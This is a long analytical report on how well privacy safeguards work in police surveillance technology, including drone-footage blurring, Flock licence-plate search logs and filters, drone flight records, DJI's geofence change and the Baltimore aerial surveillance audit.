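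These results don't give one height above which people are anonymous, because the tests used different cameras, people and scoring rules. They also don't fully separate the effects of height and distance. *TDBench* (2025) used a simulator to study detection at heights from 5 to 150 metres, partly because most real datasets lack precise camera heights. Detection generally got worse with altitude. In real search flights, *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) found that recall generally fell as each pixel covered more ground. Some older datasets are only loosely related to drones. According to *BirdsEye-RU* (2026), the DroneFace images came from a camera on a stick, at most 5 metres up, and showed 11 people.

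Height may also impair automatic blurring more than it impairs recognition. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, suggests that re-identification may lose less accuracy than other tasks when the camera moves from the ground to the air. If so, at some heights the detector could often fail to trigger the blur while a recogniser could still recognise the people left visible. A maker should test the detector and a recogniser on the same footage.

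Many drones use thermal cameras at night. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) calls thermal imaging the usual choice in low light and notes that people often fill only a few tens of pixels or fewer. Thermal video hides the colour of a coat, but it can still show someone's outline and walk. Published identification rates for thermal drone footage are hard to find, so a maker that claims anonymity for its night flights would need to measure them.

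### Who the detector misses

An average can also hide differences between groups of people, which became a legal issue in the Bridges case over police facial recognition in Wales. The evidence on such differences in detectors conflicts. Biometric Update's *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions* reports a test of eight pedestrian detectors in which accuracy was 19.67% higher for adults than for children and 7.52% higher for light-skinned than for dark-skinned people. Performance on dark-skinned people got worse in low light. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used a different set of images and found better detection of darker-skinned people. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found no significant bias by gender, ethnicity or skin tone in a newer detector.

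The differences may come from the detectors, the images or the way researchers labelled skin tone. None of these studies tested detection from drone height, where a child covers even fewer pixels than an adult. If a blurring system misses children more often than adults, it fails the people to whom privacy law usually gives the most protection, and its overall score may barely change.

### From the test set to the police archive

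A laboratory test can establish an error rate for one version of the software on one set of images, but finding the rate for a new city or camera requires further testing. FM-Anonymize, for example, includes instructions for finding German plates on bicycle trailers and e-scooters, which helped on recordings from Germany but not on PP4AV. Buettner and colleagues didn't test whether someone could identify people from the context of a scene.

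Context may be the easiest way to identify someone on Alder Street. The flight log gives the drone's position and the time, so anyone with a property map can work out whose garden a blurred figure is standing in. If that person drives away six minutes later, a plate camera at the corner may record the car. Even if each system passed its own privacy test, the department could still identify the person by combining the two systems' records. Biometric Update's *Police drone programs raise questions about use of AI, facial recognition* warns that drone policies often limit launches or storage but don't address whether police may copy the footage, share it or run facial recognition on it later.

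People in stored footage also become easier to identify as software improves. *Biometric Recognition*, Liu's slides on the FarSight project, gives results for three versions of the system, tested on the same footage with the same protocol. The system ranked the right person in its top 20 in 62.8% of searches in December 2022, 68.7% in February 2024 and 82.6% in August 2024. A blur or resolution limit that defeats today's recognisers may fail against those of 2028, so test results for either should be dated. Early deletion avoids this problem if it covers every copy, because later software can't be used on a recording that the department erased after 21 days.

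## Search logs from licence-plate camera networks

Once a police department has stored data, people's privacy depends on who searches it and why, and no laboratory test can measure that. The best evidence comes from Flock Safety's audit logs, many of which residents and reporters have obtained under US public-records laws. Flock has also added safeguards since 2025, so its network is probably the best-documented field test of compliance by design.

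An officer can search by plate number or by a description of the vehicle, in one city or across the country. Signal Cleveland, a local newsroom, explains that an agency can search statewide or nationally only if it lets the other users search its own cameras. One nationwide search can therefore appear in thousands of cities' logs. As a result, a small suburb can have hundreds of thousands of searches on record, and adding several cities' totals would count many searches more than once.

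### From a text box to a case code

Illinois bans the use of plate data for immigration enforcement, but records from the city of Danville show that police around the country made more than 4,000 searches for immigration reasons between June 2024 and May 2025, according to Reason. Officers at that time typed their reasons into a text box. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found "TBD" entered as the reason for more than 6,300 searches, according to IBTimes Australia's *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'*.

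Flock first responded with a keyword filter, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) dates to 12 June 2025. The ACLU says officers soon found that the filter accepted "investigation" or even "hehehe".

Filtering searches by reason does not restrict who has access. In August 2025, Flock's chief executive acknowledged limited pilots with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and conceded that Flock had not created separate permissions for federal users (Langley, 2025, *Ensuring Local Compliance*). That month the Illinois Secretary of State announced that his office's audit had found Customs and Border Protection using Illinois plate data. Flock paused the pilots, put federal users in their own category and said it would not add them to statewide or nationwide searches.

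In December 2025, Flock made officers choose an offence from a menu based on federal crime-reporting categories. Flock Safety (2026), in an email to Californian police, said this would make audit reports clearer. The menu does make searches easier to count, but auditors can no longer use free-text entries such as "asdfg" to identify officers to question. Paul Shannon, an activist quoted in Matter News' *Columbus City Council meets to discuss Flock amid rising public scrutiny*, points out that free text at least showed which agencies gave a valid reason.

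On 13 August 2026, Flock announced its largest set of changes, which Langley (2026) describes in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. The table lists them alongside the earlier changes.

| Safeguard | Date | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | From June 2025 | Leaves a city's cameras out of searches whose stated reason contains a blocked term | The officer's words, the list of terms, and someone having turned it on |
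| Offence menu | December 2025 | Requires an offence type for every search | The officer's choice |
| Case code | Optional from July 2025, mandatory by the end of 2026 | Ties each search to a case; officers can skip it in an emergency, but an administrator must review the search | The vehicle having something to do with that case |
| Audit Assistance | Optional from April 2026, mandatory by the end of 2026 | Flags unusual activity | The login, the definition of "unusual", and the reviewer |
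| Lockout | Announced August 2026 | Suspends a user whose activity looks abnormal until an administrator reviews it | The same as Audit Assistance |
| Offence filter for sharing | Announced August 2026 | Lets a city choose the offences for which other agencies may search its cameras | The offence the officer selects |
| Seven-day retention | Recommended default from August 2026 | Deletes plate data after a week unless police preserve it as evidence | The clock, and the decision about what counts as evidence |

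Audit Assistance looks for patterns such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Another such pattern is an officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers, according to Techlicious. These checks have an advantage over the filter and the menu because they don't depend on the officer's stated reason.

Deleting plate data after seven days protects drivers regardless of what officers intend. Columbus, Ohio, reported 927,279 distinct plates read in 30 days and 5,080 searches over the same period, so most of its stored data probably concerned drivers nobody was looking for. But existing customers keep their current retention periods, and police can still choose to keep data longer.

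Langley supports the shorter period with the finding that over 90% of searches "without a full plate" happen within a week. The ACLU quotes Flock as saying this about roughly 90% of *all* searches, but Langley's figure excludes searches for a known plate, which an officer would use to follow a particular person. That officer could also get around the shorter period by searching every week, since nine weekly searches cover two months. Audit Assistance is supposed to flag repeated searches, so the two safeguards work better together than alone.

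The ACLU thinks the shorter retention period may be an improvement if police can preserve only the results they need for a specific case. But if any search preserves all the data it covers, Flock could end up keeping more data than before.

None of the checks on search reasons covers hotlists, which are lists of vehicles that police want to find. Maass (2026) explains in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* that the system immediately compares each passing plate with these lists. A match can alert police without anyone running a search, so there is no search reason to filter.

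### What four sets of records contain

| Network | Period | Searches | Immigration-related, by stated reason | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus police | November 2023 to mid-2026 | 19.6 million | Up to 15,577 | 1 in 1,260 |
| Shaker Heights police | 20 December 2025 to 30 April 2026 | About 700,000 | 282 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Cleveland police | Late December 2025 to mid-May 2026 | Nearly 8 million | 168, disputed | 1 in 48,000 |
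| Cleveland school district | June 2026 | 141,032 | Not reported | Unknown |

These rates can't be used to rank the cities because they cover different periods, the people counting used different search terms, and Columbus had no filter for most of its period.

Columbus officials correctly described their 15,577 searches as less than 1% of the total, but that is still about 16 a day. WVXU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* reports that about 600 of the searches came from agencies with a 287(g) agreement, under which local police carry out some federal immigration enforcement. Excluding those agencies would have removed only about 4% of the searches.

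Reports put the number of searches by Columbus's own officers at 20, six or one. A footnote to the audit's summary, quoted by Matter News, explains the difference. Officers ran 14 of the 20 searches to give general assistance to Homeland Security Investigations. The other six came from one instance in February 2025, when an officer searched for a vehicle and gave "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) as the reason.

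Deputy Chief Tim Myers estimated that the department's new restrictions, if applied from the start, would have cut the total by 98%, to about 300. The restrictions include the keyword filter, an opt-out from sharing with 287(g) agencies, and an end to national and statewide sharing. The estimate combines two effects. Ending national sharing keeps out an agency in Texas whatever reason it gives. The filter blocks searches that mention immigration, and the audit also used stated reasons to decide which searches to count. On that measure, the filter would look almost perfect even if officers had started giving other reasons. The estimate is therefore better evidence for cutting off access than for filtering by keyword.

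The Columbus audit also failed to flag an officer who had searched for one vehicle more than 200 times. A USA Today database revealed the searches, and the police chief said the city didn't believe they were part of an investigation, according to WYSU's *Ginther suspends Columbus' use of Flock license plate cameras* (2026). The mayor suspended the network on 3 September 2026, and the city began covering its 65 cameras. The audit's published findings mostly concern immigration, which may explain the omission. Counting how often each officer searched for the same plate would have found this case.

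Apparently, nobody had turned on Shaker Heights' filter during the period its records cover. News 5 Cleveland's *Shaker Heights changes Flock camera policy* counts 282 searches that list immigration and reports that nearly all of the network's search traffic came from outside agencies. Shake Off Flock, the local campaign, counted 273 searches listing immigration over three months.

Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. In News 5's monthly figures, immigration searches fell from 49 per 100,000 outside searches in the first month to 30 per 100,000 over the next ten weeks. If Shaker Heights had turned on its filter in late January, it could have credited the filter with a 38% reduction that happened without it. The city has since barred federal agencies, agencies outside Ohio and those with 287(g) agreements, so it no longer has to rely on the reasons those agencies give for their searches.

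Other cities have had similar trouble with settings. Police in Dayton, Ohio, found 7,100 search requests citing immigration and said that a former commander had not put the required safeguards in place. The police chief called it "user error" (WYSU, 2026). In Boston, Flock made the error. Police had confirmed with the company that outside sharing was off, but three days into a trial they found that other agencies had access, according to Biometric Update's *Flock's nationwide surveillance network faces mounting scrutiny*.

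Mountain View, California, turned off its cameras in February 2026 after its police found that outside agencies had been able to search them without the department's approval. A month later, Flock Safety acknowledged in *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026) that some Californian networks had been inadvertently open to out-of-state police in 2025. Flock could not determine the cause in every case because its earlier logs lacked the necessary detail. It now permanently logs every change to an agency's sharing settings, which should help settle such disputes.

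A city may know little about its own network, as the Cleveland school district's records show. *CMSD said outside agencies searched its Flock data 130,000 times* (Wild, 2026) points out that the district had described access as local. WVXU's *Activists cheer Cleveland schools decision not to extend Flock camera contract* (2026) gives an audit's breakdown of searches in June 2026. Of 141,032 searches, the district made 16 and Cleveland police made 10,832. Agencies elsewhere made the other 92%, more than half of them from outside Ohio. The audit doesn't give the purposes of the searches, so it can't establish whether any concerned immigration. The district closed outside access in July and decided in October not to renew the contract for its 201 cameras.

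### Cleveland's disputed drone

Cleveland's police network had its immigration filter on from 17 November 2025, but a cleveland.com investigation, reproduced in IRTF Cleveland's *Records show Cleveland's Flock network used for immigration searches*, found 163 searches citing immigration between 28 December and 27 January, including 55 marked "civil". Many of the searches came from the Texas Department of Public Safety and from Florida's wildlife police, which 404 Media separately found was running plate searches for ICE.

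Signal Cleveland and News 5 Cleveland both found 168, five more than cleveland.com, probably because their counts cover somewhat different sets of records. An earlier Signal Cleveland analysis found almost 250, but it also looked for "ICE", "Border Patrol", "Homeland Security" and "customs". A figure of nearly 2,000 refers to searches in 2025 before the filter.

Cleveland officials say none of the disputed searches reached the plate cameras. The city was testing drones for its fire and ambulance services, and a spokesman told Signal Cleveland (2026) that Flock had mistakenly connected the drone network to the police network. Nationwide searches then reached the drones and appeared in the city's log, but the drones could not return plate results. Flock agreed that the networks had been connected and said it had shared no images.

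This explanation is plausible because each network has its own filter setting, so a new drone network could easily have lacked the cameras' protection. The city later released updated logs containing none of the 168 searches, as one would expect if Flock had separated the two networks. But removing the entries also made the explanation harder for outsiders to check.

There are also reasons for doubt. The spokesman told cleveland.com that the mistake lasted a few days, but the 163 searches came from a 30-day period. If he is right, they should all fall on those few days, which anyone with the original log could check. Flock officials said the ambulance drones can't read plates digitally, though an operator could zoom in on one. Yet Flock markets its drone software as offering "license plate recognition with real-time hotlist hits during flight", and the official Signal Cleveland asked about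 the marketing document did not know of it. The ambulance drones may well lack that feature, but nobody has published the configuration that would confirm it.

The updated logs also contained 12 searches from late February labelled "Drugs/Narcotics – ICE STORM". They came from a sheriff's office in South Carolina, where a 2025 operation of that name had involved ICE. The filter should include the term "ICE", and Flock could not immediately explain why these searches appeared. The city cannot dismiss them as easily as the original 168, although their main purpose might have been a drug investigation.

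The log gives the number of networks in each search but not which cameras returned an image, so it can't settle the matter. City officials had said they regularly audited the searches, yet they took months to notice these ones. Cleveland has since shut off outside access. Its council voted 9–6 to extend the contract by six months, with a ban on outside access without a warrant, according to WVXU's *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails*.

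### Measuring a filter that keeps no record of its blocks

Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) states that the platform "doesn't process, store, or log any prohibited queries". This protects some information about the searches, but a city then can't use its own log to calculate what share of prohibited searches the filter blocks. Suppose a log contains 12 immigration searches that got through. The log would look the same whether the filter had blocked 12,000 others (99.9% of the total) or only 12 (half).

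Outsiders may be able to estimate the missing number. According to Flock, the filter excludes only networks that have turned it on, so a nationwide search for an immigration reason should still appear in the logs of cities without it. Researchers could count such searches in an unfiltered city's log and check whether they also appear in Cleveland's. They would have to use nationwide searches, because a search confined to Texas would not have reached Cleveland even without the filter.

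Activists in Appleton, Wisconsin, matched searches across logs to recover reasons their city had redacted. They compared the city's log with less redacted logs from other agencies, matching entries by agency, time and number of networks searched. NBC 26's *Group accuses Appleton police of misleading public over Flock data* reports that they identified five immigration searches between July 2025 and April 2026, when an average month had at least 500,000 searches. Five is a minimum because the group could match only searches that appeared in another available log. The matches also don't show that an Appleton camera found a vehicle or that anyone faced immigration enforcement as a result.

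Published estimates of the filter's catch rate by this method are hard to find, and making one will get harder as more cities turn their filters on. Flock could solve this by publishing a daily count of blocked searches for each network, without plates or officers' names. A city could also arrange test searches with forbidden terms and check whether its cameras return any results.

Either approach would measure how well the filter catches words, not how well it stops immigration searches. Cleveland's logs contained almost 250 searches with immigration-related terms and more than 60,000 labelled "other". If 1% of those labelled "other" were for immigration enforcement, they would add more than 600 searches, over twice the number with immigration-related terms. There is no evidence that the true share is 1%. It could be zero, and the logs don't contain enough information to estimate it.

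### Counting misuse

Flock says that officers who misuse its system are a small share of its 140,000 active users. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of misuse. That is about one user in 2,800, but it includes only known cases. The ACLU argues that nobody knows whether Flock's audit tool catches 95% of violators or 5%. If 50 cases were 95% of the total, there would be about 53 offenders, but if they were 5%, there would be 1,000, or one user in 140.

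Flock's tool has exposed some misuse. Langley says its reviews have been associated with the arrests of several officers. Police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees in August 2026 after the tool revealed misuse. More than a third of Flock's customers had adopted it voluntarily by then, and making it mandatory should expose more cases. A rise in arrests could therefore reflect better detection, even if misuse has stayed the same or fallen.

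One of the Savannah cases shows that a log identifies the account used for a search, but not necessarily the person who made it. IBTimes UK's *Savannah Police Officer Fired for Giving Flock Login to ICE Agent Husband* describes 983 searches on an officer's account, covering 97 plates. Her husband, an ICE agent, had used her login, and she said he had made most of the searches. The department didn't share its data with ICE, but the system recorded these as a local officer's searches. She had broken department policy, but investigators did not find that she had broken Georgia's plate-reader law, which permits sharing with federal agencies for law enforcement. Flock has since required a second form of identification at login, although a willing officer could probably help someone past that too.

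People outside the police found other cases. In Milwaukee, prosecutors allege that an officer searched for a woman he was dating and her former partner 179 times, giving "investigation" as his reason each time. According to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*, one of the two found the searches on a public website that collects Flock logs. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that has sued over plate cameras, lists a Florida deputy arrested after reporters noticed unusual patterns in audit data. Both discoveries depended on public logs with enough detail to identify a plate or a pattern. When a city removes names and plates from its logs, it protects the people its officers searched for but makes misuse harder for outsiders to detect.

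In September 2026, prosecutors in Indianapolis charged five current or former officers, one of whom had allegedly made more than 4,400 improper searches over about 20 months. That averages seven a day, which should exceed any reasonable alert threshold. A single search that shows an officer where a former partner parks would be much harder to detect and could do serious harm.

At a Senate hearing that month, Senator Josh Hawley said Flock had acknowledged that it "conducts very little oversight of client searches". The company leaves most of this oversight to the police agencies that buy its cameras, but the Institute for Justice says its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, has shown that understaffed auditors can't review the records effectively.

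The police also have a case for accepting some of this risk. Myers says the cameras helped with about 60% of Columbus's homicide cases in 2025, and Langley credits Flock with helping to solve more than a million crimes a year. These figures don't show how many crimes would go unsolved without the cameras, because police might have solved some of them anyway. Even if the benefits are as large as the police believe, they are a reason to improve the safeguards, but they don't show that the existing ones work.

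A department could learn more by checking a random sample of all its searches, including those that no tool had flagged. A 5% sample of Columbus's 5,080 searches in 30 days would be 254 searches. At 15 minutes each, comparing them with case files and duty rosters would take about 64 hours a month. Mandatory case codes would make this quicker. The check would expose officers who had no case at all, but probably not most of those who entered a real case number from an unrelated investigation.

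## Flight records and location limits in drone programmes

A drone flight can leave thousands of data points, while a plate search leaves one line in a log. Drone flights should therefore be easier to audit, but only if police keep the data and let someone else examine it.

The number of flights to audit is growing quickly. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), more than 1,000 US public safety agencies received the federal waivers needed for a drone-as-first-responder programme between April 2025, when the FAA simplified the process, and February 2026. The FAA had granted 976 in the previous seven years. Some of these agencies are fire departments, and not every agency with a waiver has started a programme.

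The waiver lets an officer at a desk fly a drone across a city, far out of sight. The FAA's main concern in granting one is that the drone might hit another aircraft, so a waiver contains very little about what the camera may film.

### What drones record and what cities publish

WIRED reporters studied police drone flights in Chula Vista, California, using almost 10,000 flight records with 22.3 million coordinates, according to Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times*. That is about 2,200 positions per flight. A drone's own files can also include its tilt, throttle and altitude with GPS time codes, as the technology chief of the vendor RotorLab explains in Help Net Security's *Drone program compliance*.

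Police departments differ widely in how much drone flight data they publish. Los Angeles releases enough for outsiders to study a particular event. IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests* describes 31 launches over one protest in January 2026 and 32 over another in March, beginning hours before any order to disperse. Philadelphia's police had released no flight paths by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

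The San Francisco Police Department publishes a flight log and says its drone policy complies with the law and "ensures individuals' constitutional rights are protected". Bultman (2026), in *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*, reported that some data in the flight records was vague or missing.

AH Datalytics' *San Francisco Police Department, CA*, a dashboard built from the city's log, lists 7,481 flights between 16 May 2024 and 30 June 2026, with a median length of 14 minutes. About 12% have no case number. Some of these may be training flights, which have no case to cite. *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026) reports 274 training flights in January 2026 alone. Only 5,431 flights in the log have a description of the event, so at least 1,100 have a case number but no description.

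The fields that officers do fill in are a bigger problem. Officers used to type a reason for each flight, and Gazetteer SF found that drones had been sent to big gatherings under the label "command authorized special event". In September 2025, the department replaced the text box with a short list. The City of San Francisco's *San Francisco Police Department Drone Flight Logs* lists the options as criminal investigation, training or test, major or critical incident, and fire or mutual aid. Like Flock's offence menu, the list makes flights easier to count but gives less detail about why each drone was sent.

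Fifty entries on the dashboard, dated from late February to the end of June 2026, show the effect. Police were flying more than 600 times a month by February, so these entries cover only some of the flights and the proportions may not be typical. The stated purpose of 45 is "Criminal Investigation", but 13 of those have no description or one that doesn't suggest a crime: four are "MISC", three are blank, two concern missing people, two are "MEET W/OFFICER", one is a well-being check and one is "DEMO / PROTEST".

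*SFPD drone livestreams exposed operations online for months, investigation shows* (Bopp, 2026) reports that police said they may use drones only for active criminal investigations, vehicle pursuits and training. Searching for a missing child is a good use of a drone, but it isn't usually a criminal investigation, so the label officers give such a flight matters. If they file nearly every flight under an authorised use, the log will show nearly perfect compliance whatever the drones were doing.

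The protest entry is for an 18-minute flight in Chinatown on 11 April. It does not show whether the drone was sent to respond to an attack by someone in the crowd or to film the crowd.

Case numbers are of limited help in explaining flights. Most of the 50 appear to contain the year and day police opened the case. If so, a flight on 13 June, which has no description, cites a case opened on 6 January. Police may have been working on a long investigation, or someone may have mistyped the number, but an outsider can't tell which.

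| Compliance question | Data needed | San Francisco's public log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the drone respond to an emergency call? | Times of the call and take-off | Date only |
| Was the use authorised? | A specific purpose | A broad category, often with a short description |
| Did it film a home or follow a protester? | Flight path, camera direction and zoom | A street intersection, sometimes missing |
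| Did police have a warrant or a valid exception? | Warrant number or the exception claimed | Nothing |
| Who saw the video? | List of viewers and recipients | Nothing |
| Did police delete it on time? | Deletion record for each copy | Nothing |

Police hold more data than they publish, so an auditor with access to dispatch records could answer some of these questions, but residents can't. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the public log.

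Even the number of flights is unclear. SFist's *Five Live SFPD Drone Feeds Were Publicly Available Online for Six Months* (2026) cites a newspaper's figure of more than 1,400 flights up to March 2026, a small fraction of the number implied by the city's log. Police said in August that their drones had responded to more than 4,000 incidents, according to Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026). Training flights and repeated flights to one incident could explain the difference between 4,000 incidents and 7,481 flights, but the newspaper's figure is harder to explain.

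There are good reasons not to publish exact flight paths, which could reveal where officers are waiting to make an arrest or the address of an informant. RotorLab's technology chief, Nick Donarski, suggests publishing the date, a two-hour launch window, the type of call, the drone's identifier and the patrol district. These details would show that a drone was over a protest long before trouble started without revealing whose garden it filmed. Someone independent would still need access to the full record.

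The full record must also be hard to alter. Donarski says many departments keep flight logs in ordinary spreadsheets, where anyone with permission to edit could remove an unauthorised flight without leaving a trace. He recommends computing a hash of each drone's raw file as soon as the department receives the file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, so a later edit would produce a different code. Hashing can't reveal a flight whose file never reached the department.

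### San Francisco's exposed video

None of the fields in the public log would have revealed the programme's most serious known privacy failure. In June 2026, two security researchers, Sam Curry and Maik Robert, found a web link that had been open for about six months and showed live video from five San Francisco police drones. They recorded 20 flights over roughly two days, then reported the link to Skydio, the drones' manufacturer. Access ended soon afterwards.

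According to SFist, the recordings showed arrests, hundreds of people and vehicles, and the faces of dozens of bystanders. In one clip, a drone zoomed in on a young person sitting alone on a roof wearing headphones. The ACLU of Oregon says some of the video showed furniture and people inside apartments. The link also exposed the drones' locations and six pilots' names and email addresses, according to DroneXL (2026).

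The police said people had "improperly obtained and accessed" the link without authorisation, while the researchers said they had not bypassed any security. According to Bopp, the police also said they had disabled the link and tightened their sharing rules, and that they had no information that anyone else had watched.

This last statement is weak evidence that nobody did. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, admitted that the product gave customers "no insight into who was viewing". If neither the police nor the product kept track of viewers, police would have had no such information however many people had watched. The link had also appeared in a public database that security researchers use.

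Bry wrote that nothing had technically gone wrong with the software. These links usually expire after 24 hours, and a customer can require a PIN, but the police had set this one to last a year without a PIN. He still apologised, said that Skydio had made such a link much too easy to create, and promised better controls.

He was right to treat this as a design problem. Software can't determine an officer's purpose, but it can easily block a public link that lasts a year and has no PIN, since both facts are in the settings. A maker that advertises compliance by design should at least enforce rules of this kind, which require no legal judgment and only data the maker already has.

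The exposure also shows why a feasibility check covering only the flight isn't enough. A drone could have had a valid reason to fly, stayed in permitted airspace and followed its planned route while strangers watched its video.

### Whether a permitted flight can be an unlawful search

Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, used drones to enforce its building and land-use rules. The programme began in 2019 with a search for unlicensed cannabis farms. The ACLU sued in June 2025 on behalf of three residents, arguing that inspectors had violated the California Constitution by filming homes and the land around them without warrants.

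The complaint alleged about 700 warrantless drone flights and 5,600 photographs, some from as low as 50 feet, according to High Times' *Sonoma County Drone Surveillance*. It also alleged that nearly half of the flights in 2024 were unrelated to cannabis. These are the ACLU's figures. The county declined to comment on pending litigation and stopped flying while the two sides negotiated.

Sonoma County settled the lawsuit over its drone surveillance programme in September 2026. *ACLU Settles Lawsuit with Sonoma County, Curbing Invasive Runaway Drone Surveillance Program* (ACLU of Northern California, 2026) reports that inspectors may no longer use drones to watch homes or their surroundings without a warrant, except in limited situations such as an emergency or with the owner's consent. The county must tell residents if it has filmed their homes and delete the images after 30 days, or 30 days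 after an investigation closes. It must also give the ACLU its flight logs for two years.

One plaintiff, Nichola Schmitz, is deaf and couldn't hear the drone over her farm. She learned of it only because someone else on her property pointed it out. Many people who can hear would also miss a drone while indoors or away, and they can't challenge a search they don't know about. The duty to notify residents may therefore prove as valuable as the limit on flights.

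The case was about privacy rather than airspace. Part 107 limits drones to 400 feet but sets no minimum height, so a drone 50 feet above a hot tub passes the height check. Flying lower generally keeps a drone further from other aircraft but gives it a better view of the people below, so it can improve safety while making the intrusion worse.

In CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state*, Katie Inman, a lawyer who used to work at the FAA, says drone operators must separately comply with constitutional law, state statutes and the FAA's operating rules. The US Supreme Court has allowed police in aircraft at lawful heights to look at what is visible to the naked eye. Inman notes that those aircraft had crews on board, whereas a drone can hover, fly much lower and carry a thermal camera. The ACLU adds that California's Supreme Court barred warrantless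 aerial surveillance of homes forty years ago.

A flight can therefore comply with every airspace rule and still be an unlawful search, because those rules don't cover whether a search is lawful. The Sonoma County case shows how this could happen, but it ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether those flights were unlawful.

San Francisco's voters approved police drones in 2024, but *Letter Opposing DGO 10.12*, from the city's Public Defender's Office, points out that voters can't authorise what the state or federal constitution forbids. The city's police commission approved a new drone policy in October 2026 without adding a general warrant requirement.

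Software could enforce part of the Sonoma settlement by drawing a boundary around every home and keeping the drone out unless an inspector supplied a warrant or recorded consent or an emergency. But the boundary would do little to limit what the camera can see. A drone hovering 60 metres above the street, 20 metres from a garden with a two-metre fence, could film all but the first 70 centimetres of ground behind the fence without crossing the boundary. The software would also need to control the camera's direction and zoom.

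### How DJI withdrew its geofence

Location limits are still the easiest to enforce, as NASA's verified geofence shows. The most widely used example came from DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the small-drone market. It began building no-fly zones around airports into its products in 2013 and later added places such as prisons and power stations.

In the strictest zones, a drone's motors would not start, and a drone approaching from outside would stop at the edge. In less sensitive zones, a pilot with a verified account could unlock the drone. Pilots with permission to fly in the strictest zones had to send DJI proof of it and wait for approval, which could delay firefighters and others with a lawful reason to fly.

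On 13 January 2025, DJI announced that it was adopting the FAA's maps in the United States and turning its no-fly zones there into "enhanced warning zones", where the app alerts pilots but lets them dismiss the alert and fly. DJI had made similar changes in Europe the year before. The company argued that the pilot is responsible for a flight and that Remote ID now helps authorities find people who break the rules. The FAA had never required manufacturers to install geofences. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, publicly criticised the change and worried about its effect on pilots who don't know the airspace rules.

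DJI's argument has some merit, because a private company had been deciding where people could fly, and its maps didn't always match the law. But the geofence could keep a drone on the ground, while Remote ID identifies it after takeoff, so a pilot who doesn't understand the rules benefits much more from the geofence.

The old system had its own failures. Four days before the announcement, a DJI drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles, where the FAA had restricted flights because of the Palisades Fire. The pilot's lawyers said that he had relied on the drone's geofence and that it had failed. They had an interest in saying so, but a pilot who expects the drone to stop him may well check the airspace less carefully.

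Good data on the effect of the change are hard to find. The FAA receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month, but these are sightings, often unconfirmed, and a pilot passing at speed can rarely identify the manufacturer. A rise from 120 reports one month to 132 the next could be chance, since random variation would often produce a change of about 11. A year of data would make a lasting 10% rise much clearer, but would not show whether it came from more people owning drones, better reporting or the missing geofence. A useful comparison would need records from the same sites before and after January 2025, collected by detection equipment that identifies DJI drones.

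The change matters to buyers even if incursions didn't rise. A city that bought DJI drones in 2024 might have told residents that the drones could not take off beside the airport. The update made this untrue, although the city had the same drones and nobody had found a fault in the geofence. The earlier tests were still accurate for the old software, but the drones no longer ran it.

Anyone who claims that a drone "cannot" enter an area should therefore state the software version and who can change that software, as with the ethical layer's priorities. Updates can also improve protection, and Skydio's promised changes to its video links should do so. A city could insist on approving each update, but it would then have to decide quickly on urgent security fixes.

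## Independent audits and court rulings

Residents who study search logs or flight records can see only what the police release. An auditor inside the operation or a court that orders the police to produce evidence can see more, and can compare the written rules with what the staff did.

### One pixel per person

In 2016, Baltimore's police secretly hired a contractor, Persistent Surveillance Systems, to film the city from planes. They stopped after reporters exposed the programme. In 2020 they resumed the flights for a public six-month trial, with privacy limits in the contract. The cameras photographed about 32 square miles once a second, and the police said each person would appear as roughly one pixel.

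The company chose this limit, though the technology didn't require it. It gave up detail for a wider view and believed that building a resolution limit into its software would answer privacy concerns in advance. The Policing Project (2020), a group at New York University School of Law that audited the trial, calculated that each pixel covered about 1.45 square feet of ground, a square about 37 centimetres across. A person took up one to a few pixels and a car 15 to 20. Analysts could sometimes tell a light shirt from a dark one, but they couldn't see anyone's race or face, even when they zoomed in.

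The other limits also looked strict. Planes flew only by day. Analysts worked only on murders and attempted murders, shootings with injuries, armed robberies and carjackings, and only when police asked. They were to track people and vehicles to and from crime scenes, but not live except in emergencies. The company would delete imagery after 45 days unless an investigation needed it.

The local group Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle and two activists sued, and lost at first. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2020), two of the three judges on the Fourth Circuit appeals panel listed these safeguards and relied on the programme's "built-in limitations". They reasoned that because the planes didn't fly at night, nobody could use them to follow a person from one day to the next.

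### What the auditors saw in Baltimore

The Policing Project's audit, published three weeks later, reported that the police and the company had followed many of the rules. The planes had not flown at night, all the investigations concerned the listed crimes, and the auditors knew of no live tracking. When the police considered using the system to find people with open warrants, they decided the contract didn't allow it.

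But the police, with their lawyers' approval, had created "Supplemental Requests", a term that doesn't appear in the contract. These let analysts start somewhere other than a crime scene. In one investigation, they watched the home of a suspect's mother and tracked vehicles that came and went. In another, they followed a vehicle on three days in July and listed 11 places where it stopped. Analysts could resume tracking after a break at night, because licence-plate readers and street cameras could pick up the vehicle again on a later day.

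The auditors thought the crime-scene rule mattered because it was easy to check. Anyone can verify afterwards that a shooting happened at a given place and time. A request to watch somebody's mother's house depends on a detective's judgment, which is much harder to audit.

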